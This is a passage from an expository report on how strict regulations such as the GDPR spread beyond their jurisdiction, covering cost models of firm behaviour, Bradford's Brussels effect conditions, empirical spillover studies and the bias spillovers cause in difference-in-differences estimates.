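- Use an exemption. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.
- Move to a category with lighter duties. Chrysler designed a small car so that US environmental rules treated it as a light truck.

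New York employers could do something similar under the city's hiring law by giving a program's score less weight than another factor in their decisions.

### When the strict version goes everywhere

Suppose a firm has decided to comply in the strict market. Let N be its number of users in other markets, and m the net yearly cost per user of applying the strict rule to them. Let F be the fixed yearly cost of keeping separate versions. The firm applies the strict rule everywhere when:

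F > m × N

A hypothetical firm has 200 million users in markets that don't require the strict rule, and applying it to them would cost $0.50 per user, or $100 million in total, each year. If maintaining separate versions costs $30 million a year, the firm keeps them and saves $70 million. If it costs $150 million, the firm applies the strict rule everywhere and saves $50 million. Frankenreiter calls it a cost-based California effect when a firm applies the strictest rule it faces to all its markets because separate versions would cost more.

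The cost m includes lost revenue, such as advertising income that a privacy rule takes away. It excludes the fixed costs of compliance, such as designing a new consent system, because the firm has already paid those for the strict market. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that software usually costs a lot to develop and little to supply to one more user. Some compliance costs, however, grow with the number of users. For example, a platform that has to review more posts needs more moderators, almost in proportion to its users.

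A firm is indifferent when its number of users elsewhere equals F divided by m, which is 60 million if F is $30 million and m is $0.50. With fewer users elsewhere, it applies the strict rule everywhere, and with more, it keeps separate versions. Frankenreiter accordingly predicts that small firms are more likely to apply the strict rule everywhere, as are firms that earn more of their revenue in the strict market. This makes Google and Facebook odd examples of a cost-based effect, because few firms have more users outside the strict market. Cost could still explain their choice if F also grows with a firm's size, for instance because a large firm has more products to split.

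The same calculation applies to the other two responses. Suppose the firm earned $400 million a year in the strict market before the law, and complying there costs $200 million.

| Yearly cost of each response (invented figures, $ million) | If separate versions cost 30 | If separate versions cost 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate versions | 230 | 350 |
| Strict version everywhere | 300 | 300 |
| Withdrawal from the strict market | 400 | 400 |

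Withdrawal is the worst choice in both columns. If the strict market had earned only $250 million, the firm would stay when separate versions cost $30 million and leave when they cost $150 million. Expensive separate versions can therefore lead a firm to leave a market, as well as to apply that market's rule everywhere. Rearranging the product pays if it costs less than the cheapest alternative, which is $230 million in the first column and $300 million in the second. The cost of rearranging should include the expected fine if a regulator rejects the new design.

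### What separate versions cost

To run separate versions, an online firm has to know which users each law covers. If a second version costs $30 million a year and looking up each visitor's internet address costs almost nothing, F is about $30 million. If the firm instead had to check documents for all 300 million users, 200 million elsewhere and 100 million in the strict market, at $0.40 each, F would rise by $120 million to $150 million. The firm in the example would then switch from separate versions to the strict rule everywhere.

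When firms can easily locate their users, they are therefore less likely to apply one jurisdiction's online rule everywhere just to avoid the cost of treating users differently by location. Early writers on internet law feared that a website, being available everywhere, might have to obey every country's law at once. Frankenreiter replies that firms can now locate most users well enough, and that jurisdictions mostly don't apply their laws to a service that has taken appropriate steps to keep their residents out. Payment details and delivery addresses also help firms locate users.

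The cost of keeping separate versions depends on the legal standard as much as on the technology for identifying covered users. If a regulator fines a firm for every covered user it misses, including those on VPNs, the firm has to pay for better checks or pay the fines. Siegmann and Anderljung count both as part of this cost, although they expect a good-faith effort to be enough under EU rules on AI.

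F also depends on how early in production the two versions have to diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung call early or late "forking". If a rule requires a chatbot to identify itself as a machine, a firm can add a line of text only in that country. A rule about the data used to train the chatbot may require a second model. Firms that already make separate versions face a smaller added cost. Many global companies already have different products for China, so Siegmann and Anderljung doubt that Chinese rules would spread through firms in this way, except through Chinese companies' exports.

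The U.S. Supreme Court considered the cost of splitting production in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 bans the sale in California of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in very tight confinement, even if the farm is in another state. California imports almost all its pork, so producers elsewhere bear most of the cost. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that these producers could set aside part of their operations for California and run the rest as before, according to SCOTUSblog. Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented in part, cited the producers' claim that compliance could cost up to $348 million.

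The producers also claimed that the law would bind farmers who did not want to sell in California, according to the American Bar Association's *Supreme Court Ends Looming Legal Threat*. That can happen when a meatpacker sells cuts of the same pig in several states and finds it easier to buy only from farms that comply. In the model, the meatpacker makes this choice, and the farmer has to accept it or find another buyer.

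### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the same pattern in EU law. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that markets, other states and international institutions can do little to limit the EU's regulatory power. The term now covers two processes. In the de facto Brussels effect, firms apply EU rules outside the EU, and in the de jure effect, other governments copy them. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions for the de facto effect, each of which corresponds to part of the model:

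| Condition | Its role in the model |
|---|---|
| A large market | Makes withdrawal expensive, and leaves fewer users elsewhere relative to the strict market |
| Regulatory capacity (the expertise and power to enforce) | Makes ignoring the rule expensive |
| Strict standards | Give the firm a rule to extend, but also raise m |
| Inelastic targets (people or things that can't easily move away) | Keep the strict market's profits in place after the law |
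| Non-divisibility (firms can't easily treat markets differently) | Raises F |

The first four mostly determine whether the firm obeys the rule at all. Non-divisibility then determines whether the rule goes further.

How much a market's size matters to a firm depends on how much the firm sells there. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on US carmakers because they sold almost no cars there, but the rules did affect Japanese and Korean carmakers, which sold many. Enforcement matters too, because a firm can ignore a rule, as the Czech owner of XVideos did with the US age-verification laws. Bradford treats consumers as inelastic targets, unlike capital. Europeans won't emigrate because a product costs more, but a bank can move its trading elsewhere to escape a tax on transactions.

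A firm can't apply a lax rule everywhere, because it would break stricter laws in other jurisdictions. But a stricter rule usually costs more per user, which gives the firm more reason to confine it to one market. If one jurisdiction is stricter on consent and another on data security, a firm with a single version has to meet both, so its standard is stricter than either law requires.

Bradford describes three kinds of non-divisibility. The legal kind makes F effectively infinite. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another US company. The US authorities had cleared the deal, but the companies had to abandon it worldwide because they couldn't merge in one country and stay separate in another.

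Economic non-divisibility arises when a firm saves money by using a single production line for all its markets. Dow Chemical announced that all its products would meet the EU's chemical rules, wherever it sold them. Farmers who grow both genetically modified and unmodified crops need separate fields, equipment and storage, so some grow only varieties that the EU has approved. Other products and practices are easy to vary by market. Film distributors split DVDs into regions with a simple code, and a company can pay different minimum wages in different countries.

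Technical non-divisibility is the weakest of the three for online services. Bradford said that Google, for example, had difficulty isolating its data collection in the EU, but that new technology could remove such obstacles. Frankenreiter argues that it already has for most online services.

### Other ways a rule can spread

A firm may also extend a strict rule because customers elsewhere want it. In the model, m is then negative, and the firm applies the rule everywhere however cheap separate versions are. The firm may not have offered the better product before the law because developing it was too expensive. Suppose it costs $120 million a year and brings in an extra $0.30 from each of the firm's 300 million users, or $90 million. The firm won't develop it voluntarily. Once a law makes it pay the $120 million to serve 100 million of those users, offering the same product to the other 200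 million brings in $60 million at no extra cost.

Frankenreiter gives two more reasons. Customers may have been unable to tell which products were safe, and complying with a strict foreign law can work like a certificate. The law may also make people in other countries care more about the problem. Firms sometimes want to reassure the public too. Facebook announced its worldwide privacy changes during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained users' data. In ProMarket, an online publication about markets and regulation, Frankenreiter suggests that the wish to reassure the public may explain Facebook's decision better than the cost of separate policies.

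Firms can also spread a rule by lobbying for it. The political scientist David Vogel, who is usually credited with the term "California effect", described this in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. He argued that firms that already had to meet a high standard in one place pressed for similar laws elsewhere, partly to gain an advantage over local rivals. Many later writers say that California's emission standards led carmakers to build cleaner cars for the whole country because making two versions of each model cost too much, but according to Frankenreiter, Vogel did not claim that.

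In this model, firms that already apply the strict rule everywhere have the most reason to lobby for a similar law at home. Such a firm already pays m × N at home while its local rivals pay nothing, so the law would cost it little and raise their costs. A firm with separate versions would have to start paying m × N and would save only F, which is smaller, so it would gain only if the law hurt its rivals more.

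Governments also copy laws for reasons of their own. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels:

- Governments adopt a foreign law as a blueprint because they expect it to work. China's 2021 law on personal information gives people protections like the GDPR's against companies, though not against the state.
- The EU promotes its rules in international bodies, such as those that write technical standards.
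- Firms that already follow the EU's rules lobby for them elsewhere, and this also makes the rules cheaper to adopt.
- The EU attaches conditions to trade or to the transfer of data.

A law copied from Europe applies even to local firms that never sell there, whereas a firm's decision to use one version everywhere doesn't bind its local competitors.

### Who gains and who decides

Frankenreiter argues that these processes look alike but have very different consequences. When a firm improves its product because customers want it, customers as a group usually gain, and the firm can keep selling the old version or reverse the change. When a government copies a law, its legislators choose it and can adapt it. A cost-based effect gives people in the other market no such choice. Columbiana's consumers get expensive steel widgets they didn't want, while East Atlantica's gain, because a second production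 line would have raised prices there too.

In the earlier example, the firm saves $50 million by applying the strict rule everywhere when F is $150 million. Suppose the rule removes features that each of the 200 million users elsewhere values at $0.40 a year, but not enough to make them leave. They lose $80 million, which is more than the firm saves. Now suppose the rule instead protects each of them from $0.40 of harm that they can't see, and F is $30 million. The firm then saves $70 million by keeping separate versions, and the users miss out on $80 million of protection that a cost-based effect would have given them.

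Whether such effects are desirable therefore depends on whether the laws elsewhere were adequate. Frankenreiter objects to them because people in different places want different rules, and the world's strictest rule is unlikely to match what a typical voter in any other country wants. Uniform practice also removes the chance to learn by comparing rules. The same mechanism could spread censorship as easily as privacy protections, because it depends on a firm's costs, not on whether the rule is good.

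Bradford acknowledges that the Brussels effect can override other countries' democratic choices, and that consumers in poorer countries may prefer cheaper products to safer ones. Her defence, as Frankenreiter summarises it, is that the overridden rules may be too permissive or too weakly enforced. Businesses are often better organised than consumers, especially in American politics, and foreign rules can partly correct for that, which Frankenreiter accepts as a possible benefit. The argument is strongest where there is evidence that a legislature ignored what its voters wanted, which a lenient law alone doesn't show.

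Some critics call the spread of EU rules "regulatory imperialism". ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* argues that poorer countries adopt European rules under economic pressure, without any say in writing them, and that compliance costs hold back local firms. Its main example is the adequacy decision, by which the European Commission allows personal data to flow freely to a country whose data protection it judges equivalent to the EU's. ITIF notes that India and Kenya adopted GDPR-style laws without receiving one.

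ITIF's evidence for the economic cost is weaker than its argument about power. It cites an estimate that data restrictions cut South Africa's output by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018, but the GDPR took effect only in May 2018, so that figure can't measure the cost of copying the GDPR.

Bradford rejects the charge of imperialism. She argues that the EU wrote its rules mainly to build its own single market, that it applies them equally to European and foreign firms, and that their influence abroad is largely a by-product. Her argument is reasonable when a firm chooses one version to save money, but weaker against ITIF's complaint about adequacy decisions, where the EU sets the condition itself. Bradford treats such conditions as a separate form of influence, so she and ITIF are partly arguing about different things.

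The pork case raised the same question of self-government inside one country. Opponents of Proposition 12 objected that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. The Supreme Court refused to strike the law down on that ground, reasoning that nearly all state laws have "ripple effects" beyond their borders. Gorsuch, in a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, added that weighing pig welfare against producers' costs is a job for voters and their representatives. Most of the people who bear those costs had no vote in California, but they elect members of Congress, which can override the state's rule. Americans who object to an EU rule elect no legislature that can override it, so their government would have to negotiate with the EU.

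## Measuring whether one jurisdiction's rules change practice elsewhere

Google and Facebook announced that their new GDPR policies would apply worldwide, but two giant firms are a poor guide to the many others with users both inside and outside the EU. Researchers have measured the GDPR's effect outside the EU by comparing the wording of privacy policies, counting the third-party companies that websites contact, visiting the same websites from several countries, and asking firms for copies of personal data. Their results range from very little spillover to clear spillover.

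Each method needs a situation that the GDPR doesn't cover, so a spillover can appear only where both the firm and the user are outside the EU.

### What firms promise in their privacy policies

Frankenreiter studied the privacy policies of 693 websites, using weekly observations from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of these websites, 357 were among the most visited in the United States and belonged to firms based outside the EU. The other 336 were for users in Germany or the United Kingdom, which was still an EU member. Policies are easier to study than firms' handling of data, which is mostly hidden, and US regulators can punish a firm that breaks its own policy.

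In the two weeks around the GDPR's start, the US policies gained almost 20% new text on average. Half of the websites (178) added at least 10% between April and July 2018, compared with 20 websites between November 2017 and February 2018. New text does not necessarily raise standards for Americans, because a firm can add text that helps only Europeans. Pinterest's US policy, for example, listed rights to see, correct and delete personal data, but limited them to users in the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries).

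Frankenreiter compared the US and EU policies of the same 67 services to separate worldwide changes from EU-only ones. Amazon, for example, rewrote its British and German policies on 22 May 2018 but not its American one. On average, the share of new text was 13.7 percentage points higher in the EU policies than in their US counterparts, and the gap was at least five points for 33 of the 67 services. Differences between types of firm can't explain the gap, because the same firm wrote both policies.

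That comparison still misses clauses like Pinterest's, which appear in a single policy for everyone. Frankenreiter therefore also used hand-coded policies from 150 US websites and 96 EU websites, dated 2 April and 1 October 2018. Coders checked each policy for nine items that the GDPR requires, such as a right to have data erased, and recorded whether it included each one for everyone, only for EU users, or not at all.

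| Policies in October 2018 | Average items met, out of 9 | Policies meeting more than half |
|---|---|---|
| EU websites | 6.13 | 73 of 96 |
| US websites, for EU users | 2.98 | 52 of 150 |
| US websites, for US users | 1.23 | 10 of 150 |

Only about a fifth of the US websites that met most of the items for Europeans also met them for Americans. The spillover is larger under a weaker test. Between April and October, 44 of the 150 US websites added at least some protection for Americans, while 10 reduced it. The privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed dismissed the idea that firms quietly extend EU-only rights to everyone else.

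The GDPR could have influenced every policy in this design, so Frankenreiter had no control group and instead compared May 2018 with other periods. In the two weeks from 21 May, the average US policy grew by 410 words, more than ten times the growth in any two-week period outside May and June. The new clauses also matched the GDPR's list of requirements, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the rewriting as a whole.

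The extra protection for Americans is harder to attribute to the GDPR. Between the two coding dates, the Cambridge Analytica scandal became public in March 2018 and California passed a privacy law in June. If some firms strengthened Americans' rights in response to those events, even the small minority in the last row of the table overstates the GDPR's influence.

### Which outside companies websites contact

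When a page loads, the visitor's browser often contacts other companies' servers, including trackers' servers. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, counted the outside domains that 110,706 websites contacted from May 2017 to November 2018. The counts came from a public archive that loads website home pages about every two weeks.

They sorted the websites by where the owner was based and whether the audience included people in the EU. For each group they estimated the jump at 25 May 2018, much like a regression discontinuity with the date as the running variable:

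| Website based in | Audience in the EU | GDPR applies | Websites | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | 21,527 | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | No | Yes | 7,600 | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | Yes | Yes, for EU visitors | 12,973 | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | No | No | 68,567 | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The last row shows the spillover, which is small but precisely estimated, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.4% to −2.0% for all outside domains. It also didn't last, since the number of outside domains that set cookies had returned to its earlier level by October, and by mid-November websites in that group were contacting far more outside domains than just before the GDPR.

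The archive's computers were in California, so their visits to the sites in the third row fell outside the GDPR. The 4.5% fall is therefore also a change in treatment that the law didn't require. Sites that changed only what Europeans saw would not have contributed to it. Peukert and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from a browser extension, which separates EU users from US users, and again found a fall in both places.

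Each estimate compares a group with itself before and after late May 2018, so any other worldwide change at that time would look like a spillover. One worldwide change came a few months later, in September and October 2018, when Apple and Mozilla released browser versions that blocked many tracking cookies. The number of outside domains setting cookies then fell in all four groups, although the archive's own computers didn't use the new blocking features. If Apple and Mozilla had released them in May, the last row would have combined their effect with the GDPR's.

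Peukert and colleagues looked for similar events in May. Requests to companies other than Facebook fell too, so the scandal over Facebook's data can't be the whole explanation. Piracy websites, which already operate in a legal grey area, showed no significant change, but this is only a rough placebo test because they may rely on different advertisers. Outside companies that had disclosed collecting personal data lost about 6% of their requests relative to other companies. This suggests that privacy was the reason, but a worldwide backlash against tracking would also have hit those companies hardest.

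Some of the spillover may also come from uncertainty about which sites the law covered. The researchers inferred a site's audience from its domain ending, language and traffic rankings, so some sites in the last row probably had a few European readers. In 2018 their owners couldn't easily tell whether the GDPR applied to them, and using fewer outside companies was a way to be safe.

### The same websites from ten countries

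Researchers can also load the same page from computers in different countries and compare what each one receives. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) did this for 525 of the world's most popular websites in January 2025. They rented a server in each of ten countries, loaded each site for 60 seconds without clicking anything, and counted connections to known advertising, analytics and social media trackers. The main comparison uses the 420 sites that loaded successfully everywhere.

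The sites made an average of 4.8 tracker connections when the visitor was in Germany or Spain, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 they made when the visitor was in one of the eight other countries. The average was lowest in Germany (4.2) and highest in Australia (11.2) and California (11.7).

These figures describe visitors who ignore the cookie banner. In a sample of 36 sites, visitors who ignored the banner got 48.5% fewer connections than those who accepted in Germany, and 21.1% fewer in California. If those percentages held for all the sites, a German who accepted everything would get about 8 connections per site and a Californian about 15. The German would then get about 45% fewer connections than the Californian, compared with 64% fewer when both ignore the banner.

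The pattern of cookie banners shows which firms treat countries differently:

- 119 of the 420 sites (28%) showed a banner in all ten countries.
- 97 showed none anywhere.
- 72 showed one in exactly two countries, and for 68 of them the two were Germany and Spain.

Yu and colleagues interpret the 28% as a "moderate Brussels effect" but conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU and does little for others.

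Even 28% may be too high an estimate of spillover. The researchers counted any on-screen notice about data collection as a banner, and nearly all the privacy laws in the ten countries require some kind of notice. A site in São Paulo may show a banner because of Brazilian law or because its software displays one by default. With data from a single month, nobody can tell whether EU law spread banners or they became common everywhere for other reasons.

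The tracker counts have the opposite problem, because a site that removed a tracker for all its visitors in response to the GDPR would have the same number of connections in every country, as would a site that never changed anything. The 50.5% gap therefore measures how differently sites treat visitors from different countries, and does not estimate what the GDPR changed outside Europe.

An earlier crawl, reported in *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023), found a similar split further down the popularity ranking. About 47% of the 10,000 most popular websites showed a banner to visitors from the EU, and less than 30% showed one to visitors elsewhere. The crawl found no measurable effect of Brazilian or Californian privacy law on tracking cookies.

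### What a crawler can miss

Rented servers are convenient, but websites can detect that a visit comes from a data centre. Gamero-Garrido, Singh and colleagues (2025) therefore used home internet connections in *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU*. If websites show fewer advertisements to suspected robots, the tracker counts of Yu and colleagues are too low. The comparison between countries is still sound if websites do this equally everywhere, but they may not. Tests comparing VPN connections with local ones, for example, found almost no difference in Germany and a large one in India.

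The choice of websites matters as much as the connection. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that, on average, only 45% of the 50 most visited sites in an EU country were among the top 1,000 on a widely used global list. Yu and colleagues took 525 sites from the same list, all with .com addresses, so they also crawled popular sites with each country's own domain ending, such as .de for Germany. The German sites averaged 0.9 tracker connections and the Australian sites 14.1. The two groups differ in many ways besides the law, so this comparison can't isolate the GDPR's effect. But it shows that popular .com sites don't represent well what people in one country encounter online.

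### Asking companies for personal data

Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*, tested whether firms honour the right, which both Europeans and Canadians have, to receive a copy of their personal data. Between 19 April and 11 May 2018, when many firms were finishing their preparations for the GDPR, nine people in Canada and eight in the EU sent 80 requests to airlines and social networks that operated in both places. The researchers compared the answers with those in two studies from 2013.

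Mahieu and colleagues found that firms' compliance with requests for data had improved for Canadians as well as Europeans, and attribute this to the GDPR. Canada's federal privacy law had not changed for the Canadian users, so it couldn't explain the improvement in how firms treated them. Answering a request takes staff and working systems, so requests test more than the wording of a firm's policy, which lawyers can rewrite on their own.

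The comparison's weak point is the five years between the two sets of requests. If firms everywhere had become better at handling such requests in that time, for instance because a social network had built a download tool for all its users, the improvement would look like a Brussels effect. The Cambridge Analytica scandal had also broken weeks before the requests went out. Similar requests to Canadian firms with no European customers could have shown the general trend.

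Some of the companies were also based in the EU, so the GDPR covers their handling of Canadians' data too. Only the answers Canadians got from companies based elsewhere can reveal a spillover, which leaves considerably fewer than 80 requests. The participants were the researchers and their colleagues and acquaintances, who may have followed up more persistently than most customers would.

### Enforcement as the explanation

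Mahieu and colleagues think that the threat of enforcement was the main reason firms changed worldwide. The EU's previous law gave people nearly the same right to a copy of their data, but the maximum fine was €600,000 in Spain and £500,000 in the United Kingdom. The GDPR raised it to €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Because the rule barely changed while the penalty rose, the change in firms' behaviour is good evidence that the penalty matters. But regulators hadn't yet fined anyone under the GDPR in spring 2018, so firms were reacting to fines they expected, and perhaps also to the publicity around the new law.

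Yu and colleagues also attribute the differences between countries to enforcement. They rate enforcement as high in Germany and Spain, because regulators across the EU had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. They rate it as medium in Australia, Canada, South Korea and California, and low in Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa. Brazil's law closely follows the GDPR, but its regulator has mostly punished data breaches, and the sites they tested made far more tracker connections there than in Germany or Spain.

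The enforcement ranking matches the results only for the high-enforcement countries. Australia and California have medium enforcement but more tracking than any of the four low-enforcement countries. The type of law matches the results somewhat better, because Australia and California let firms track people until they object, while the low-enforcement countries require consent in advance. Both high-enforcement countries are in the EU, so the data can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of EU law or the size of the EU market.

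A comparison inside the EU keeps the law and the market the same and lets enforcement vary. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), the measure of compliance is the share of cookie banners with a button to reject cookies:

| Country | Recent banners with a reject button | Cases about cookies | Total fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 61% | 15 | None listed |
| Austria | 44% | 19 | None listed |
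| Finland | 44% | 5 | €1.1 million |
| France | 42% | 43 | €645 million |
| Ireland | 40% | 4 | €225 million |
| Germany | 38% | 25 | None listed |
| Italy | 38% | 21 | €52 million |

Neither the number of cases nor total fines correlates with compliance across these seven countries. This is weak evidence that enforcement doesn't work, because regulators may bring more cases where compliance is poor, and a few huge fines can make up most of a country's total. A decision in one country can also change cookie banners in others. France's regulator ruled on 31 December 2021 that Google's banner broke the rules, and Google said in April 2022 that it would redesign it. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* links a rise in reject buttons to both dates. Some websites changed at once, and others waited for Google.

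### Why the four methods disagree

A hypothetical website shows how differences in method can produce most of the disagreement about spillovers. Suppose an American site loads 20 trackers for every visitor before the GDPR. Afterwards it loads 12 for Europeans and 17 for Americans, and without the law it would have loaded 19 for everyone. The spillover on Americans is therefore a reduction of two trackers. A before-and-after count of American visitors' trackers gives a reduction of three, because it includes the general trend. A crawl from both places after the law shows only that Europeans get five fewer trackers than Americans, which doesn't reveal the spillover. A study of privacy policies might also miss it, because the site's US policy may not have changed.

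The small fall that Peukert and colleagues found is compatible with the large gap that Yu and colleagues found, because the first is a change over time and the second is a difference between places at one moment.

Firms also find some practices easier to vary by region than others. A firm can limit the right to delete data to Europeans with one sentence in its privacy policy. Removing an advertising or analytics service for Europeans alone takes more work, because these services are built into the site. Frankenreiter notes that a study of privacy policies would miss changes to these services.

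Differences between the samples also matter. In Peukert and colleagues' data, less popular sites account for most of the fall in outside domains, and there is no clear fall among the 1,000 most visited. Frankenreiter looked mainly at very popular sites, as did Yu and colleagues. Mahieu and colleagues chose multinational airlines and social networks, which have reason to use one procedure for customers on both sides of the Atlantic.

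Firms may also have changed their approach since 2018. Airbnb's April 2018 policy let any user ask for their data to be erased, but from January 2019 Airbnb offered this only "in certain jurisdictions". By 2025 treating visitors differently by location was routine. In almost a quarter of the page loads in the ten-country crawl, the site contacted a geolocation server run by OneTrust, a company that sells consent banners. A firm that hurriedly applied the GDPR to everyone in 2018 could easily have limited it to Europeans later. This is a guess, because none of the four studies followed the same websites from 2018 to 2025.

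### Costs, customers and copied laws

The cost model predicts that small firms, and firms with more business in the strict market, are more likely to apply one rule everywhere. Frankenreiter tested this on 70 US websites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users. The share of European visitors made no significant difference, and larger sites were more likely than smaller ones to apply one rule everywhere. For a typical online shop with 10% of its visitors from the EU, the estimated probability of doing so was about 24% with 22 million monthly visits and 40% with 113 million.

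A dating or adult site with 22 million visits had an estimated 81% probability of going worldwide. Frankenreiter suggests that people are more willing to use such services if they trust the sites with their data, which supports customer demand as a reason for doing so. Large firms may also have wanted to reassure the public and persuade American regulators that new laws were unnecessary. These explanations are plausible, but the study covered only 70 websites in several industries, so the estimate for dating and adult sites probably rests on very few cases.

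The cost explanation better fits the fall in the use of outside services, which came mostly from smaller sites. A small site gains little from keeping a second version with more trackers. The GDPR can also make a site jointly liable for violations by the companies whose services it uses, so dropping a service removes a risk as well as a cost. Peukert and colleagues add that some firms may have expected similar laws at home, or wanted the option of entering the EU market later. They can't tell from their data which of these reasons mattered most.

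Governments that copied the GDPR seem to have changed websites much less than the EU did. South Korea requires consent in advance, as the EU does. Yet when Yu and colleagues crawled popular South Korean sites, 76% connected to at least one tracker and only 1.8% showed a banner. Among the global sites, 68 showed banners only in Germany and Spain, and ten showed them only in Germany, Spain and Brazil.

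## How spreading rules distort the comparison

When an American website responds to the GDPR by cutting tracking for all its visitors, it no longer shows what would have happened without the law, so a study that uses it as a comparison underestimates the law's effect. The problem is common because most studies of the GDPR's economic effects use difference-in-differences, which needs an unaffected comparison group. CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper by the French data protection authority, lists this spread of EU rules abroad, known as the Brussels effect, among the threats to those comparison groups. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, notes that the GDPR covers most of Europe, which leaves few similar countries to compare.

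### When firms elsewhere adopt the rule

Let t be the law's effect on the firms it covers, and suppose that a share p of the comparison firms adopt the same rule with the same effect. Without the law, both groups would have changed by c. With it, the covered firms change by c + t and the comparison firms by c + pt, so:

difference-in-differences = (c + t) − (c + pt) = t(1 − p)

If a privacy law removes 10 trackers per website (t = −10) and 40% of the comparison websites follow it, the estimate is −6. If all of them follow it, the estimate is zero, even though the law changed every website in the study. The estimate equals the full effect only if every firm limits its changes to the market where the law applies. Checks for earlier trends can't detect this bias, because the two groups do move in parallel until the law starts.

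Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, gives the general version:

difference-in-differences = total effect on the treated − average spillover on the comparison group

Here the total effect is −10 and the average spillover is 0.4 × −10 = −4. Spillover shrinks the estimate when it is in the same direction as the law's effect and inflates it when it is in the opposite direction.

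The error may be small for the GDPR's effect on trackers. Websites not covered by the law contacted about 2% fewer outside domains after it took effect. If the 227 comparison websites in the tracking study, which averaged 19.4 trackers afterwards, had the same percentage drop, the spillover would be about −0.4 trackers per website and the corrected estimate would be −4.3 instead of −3.9. Other outcomes could have much larger spillovers.

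Spillovers also mean that "the effect of the law" can refer to several quantities. Butts uses "direct effect" for the effect a law would have if no other place had one. The total effect compares places under all the existing laws with the same places under none. The switching effect is the change from one place adopting a law, given the laws elsewhere. Suppose the first state to pass a privacy law removes 10 trackers per website for its residents. By the time 20 states have such laws, national firms have removed 6 trackers for everyone, so the next state's law removes only 4 more. That state's legislature needs the switching effect of 4, but Congress, judging all the state laws together, needs the total effect of 10.

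### When activity crosses the border

Suppose that two countries each gain 100 data centres a year, and a law in one leads investors to build 10 of its centres in the other. The countries now gain 90 and 110, so the estimated effect is (90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20. The law moved 10 data centres without reducing the total, but the estimate counts each of them twice. The same happens with VPN users who appear to be in a comparison state. If the 10 centres had spread evenly over ten comparison countries, each would have gained 101 and the estimate would have been −11. The error is therefore largest when activity moves to the place chosen for comparison.

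A law can also draw activity into a country. Many countries restrict sending personal data abroad, which gives firms a reason to process it at home. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, counted data centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They used a language model to grade the strictness of each country's law from 0 to 6, and treated the 71 countries that reached level 4, the GDPR's level, as having such a law. Across all countries, openings rose by 0.7 a year, but the standard error was larger than the estimate. In countries whose industries sell mostly to consumers, and so handle more personal data, openings rose by 1.3 a year, or about a third. That increase is not statistically significant after a correction for testing six subgroups (P = 0.18), but it is when the researchers cap extreme values (P = 0.001).

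Some of the estimated gain of 1.3 data centres a year may be double counting. The consumer-facing group has 38 countries with a strict law and 39 without. In the worst case, every extra data centre in the 38 would otherwise have opened in one of the 39. The average loss in the 39 would then nearly equal the average gain in the 38, so the estimate would be almost twice the true gain. The true gain would be about 0.7 a year per country, and the laws would not have changed the number of data centres worldwide.

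Kässi and Lehdonvirta looked for such relocation by adding up the openings in the other countries of each adopter's region, and found no change after the adopter's law. Their test misses the most likely moves because it covers only nearby countries. The GDPR lets personal data flow freely within the EU, so it mainly gives firms a reason to bring processing in from outside, such as from the United States. Kässi and Lehdonvirta argue that distance makes such moves impractical, because a signal takes more than 80 milliseconds between continents and less than 20 within a region. This delay matters for a video call but much less for stored records or overnight analysis. The test may also miss moves within the EU. Kässi and Lehdonvirta say it would detect a shift from Germany to Ireland, but the United Nations scheme behind their regions puts Germany in Western Europe and Ireland in Northern Europe.

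Their evidence that the laws caused the openings is better. Openings of cryptocurrency mining centres, which don't handle personal data, didn't increase, so a general building boom or a subsidy for data centres is an unlikely explanation. But a law can cause openings in one country by preventing them in another, and the comparison with mining centres can't rule that out.

### Which effect each remedy recovers

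| Remedy | What it recovers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Drop exposed comparison units | Total effect on the treated | Fewer, less similar units to compare |
| Grade units by exposure | Effect of more exposure compared with less | Misses anything that reaches all units equally |
| Model spillover by distance | Total effect, and spillover at each distance | Needs a limit beyond which nothing spreads |
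| Synthetic control with spillover | Effect on the treated place and on each exposed one | Needs a correct list of exposed places |
| Compare one firm's versions across markets | Effect in the covered market minus the spillover | Misses changes the firm makes everywhere |

### Dropping exposed units

The simplest remedy is to leave out comparison units that the law may have reached, such as American websites with many European visitors. The study of California's breach notification law did this by comparing only local businesses and excluding neighbouring states.

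The choice of comparison area can change a study's conclusion. The US Empowerment Zones programme gave tax incentives to businesses in selected poor neighbourhoods. Butts describes two evaluations of it. One compared the zones with neighbourhoods that had qualified but were not selected, most of them far away, and found large falls in poverty. The other compared them with areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found almost no effect. Both results make sense if the nearby areas also benefited. Researchers often prefer nearby areas because they are similar, but these are also the most likely to be affected by the policy.

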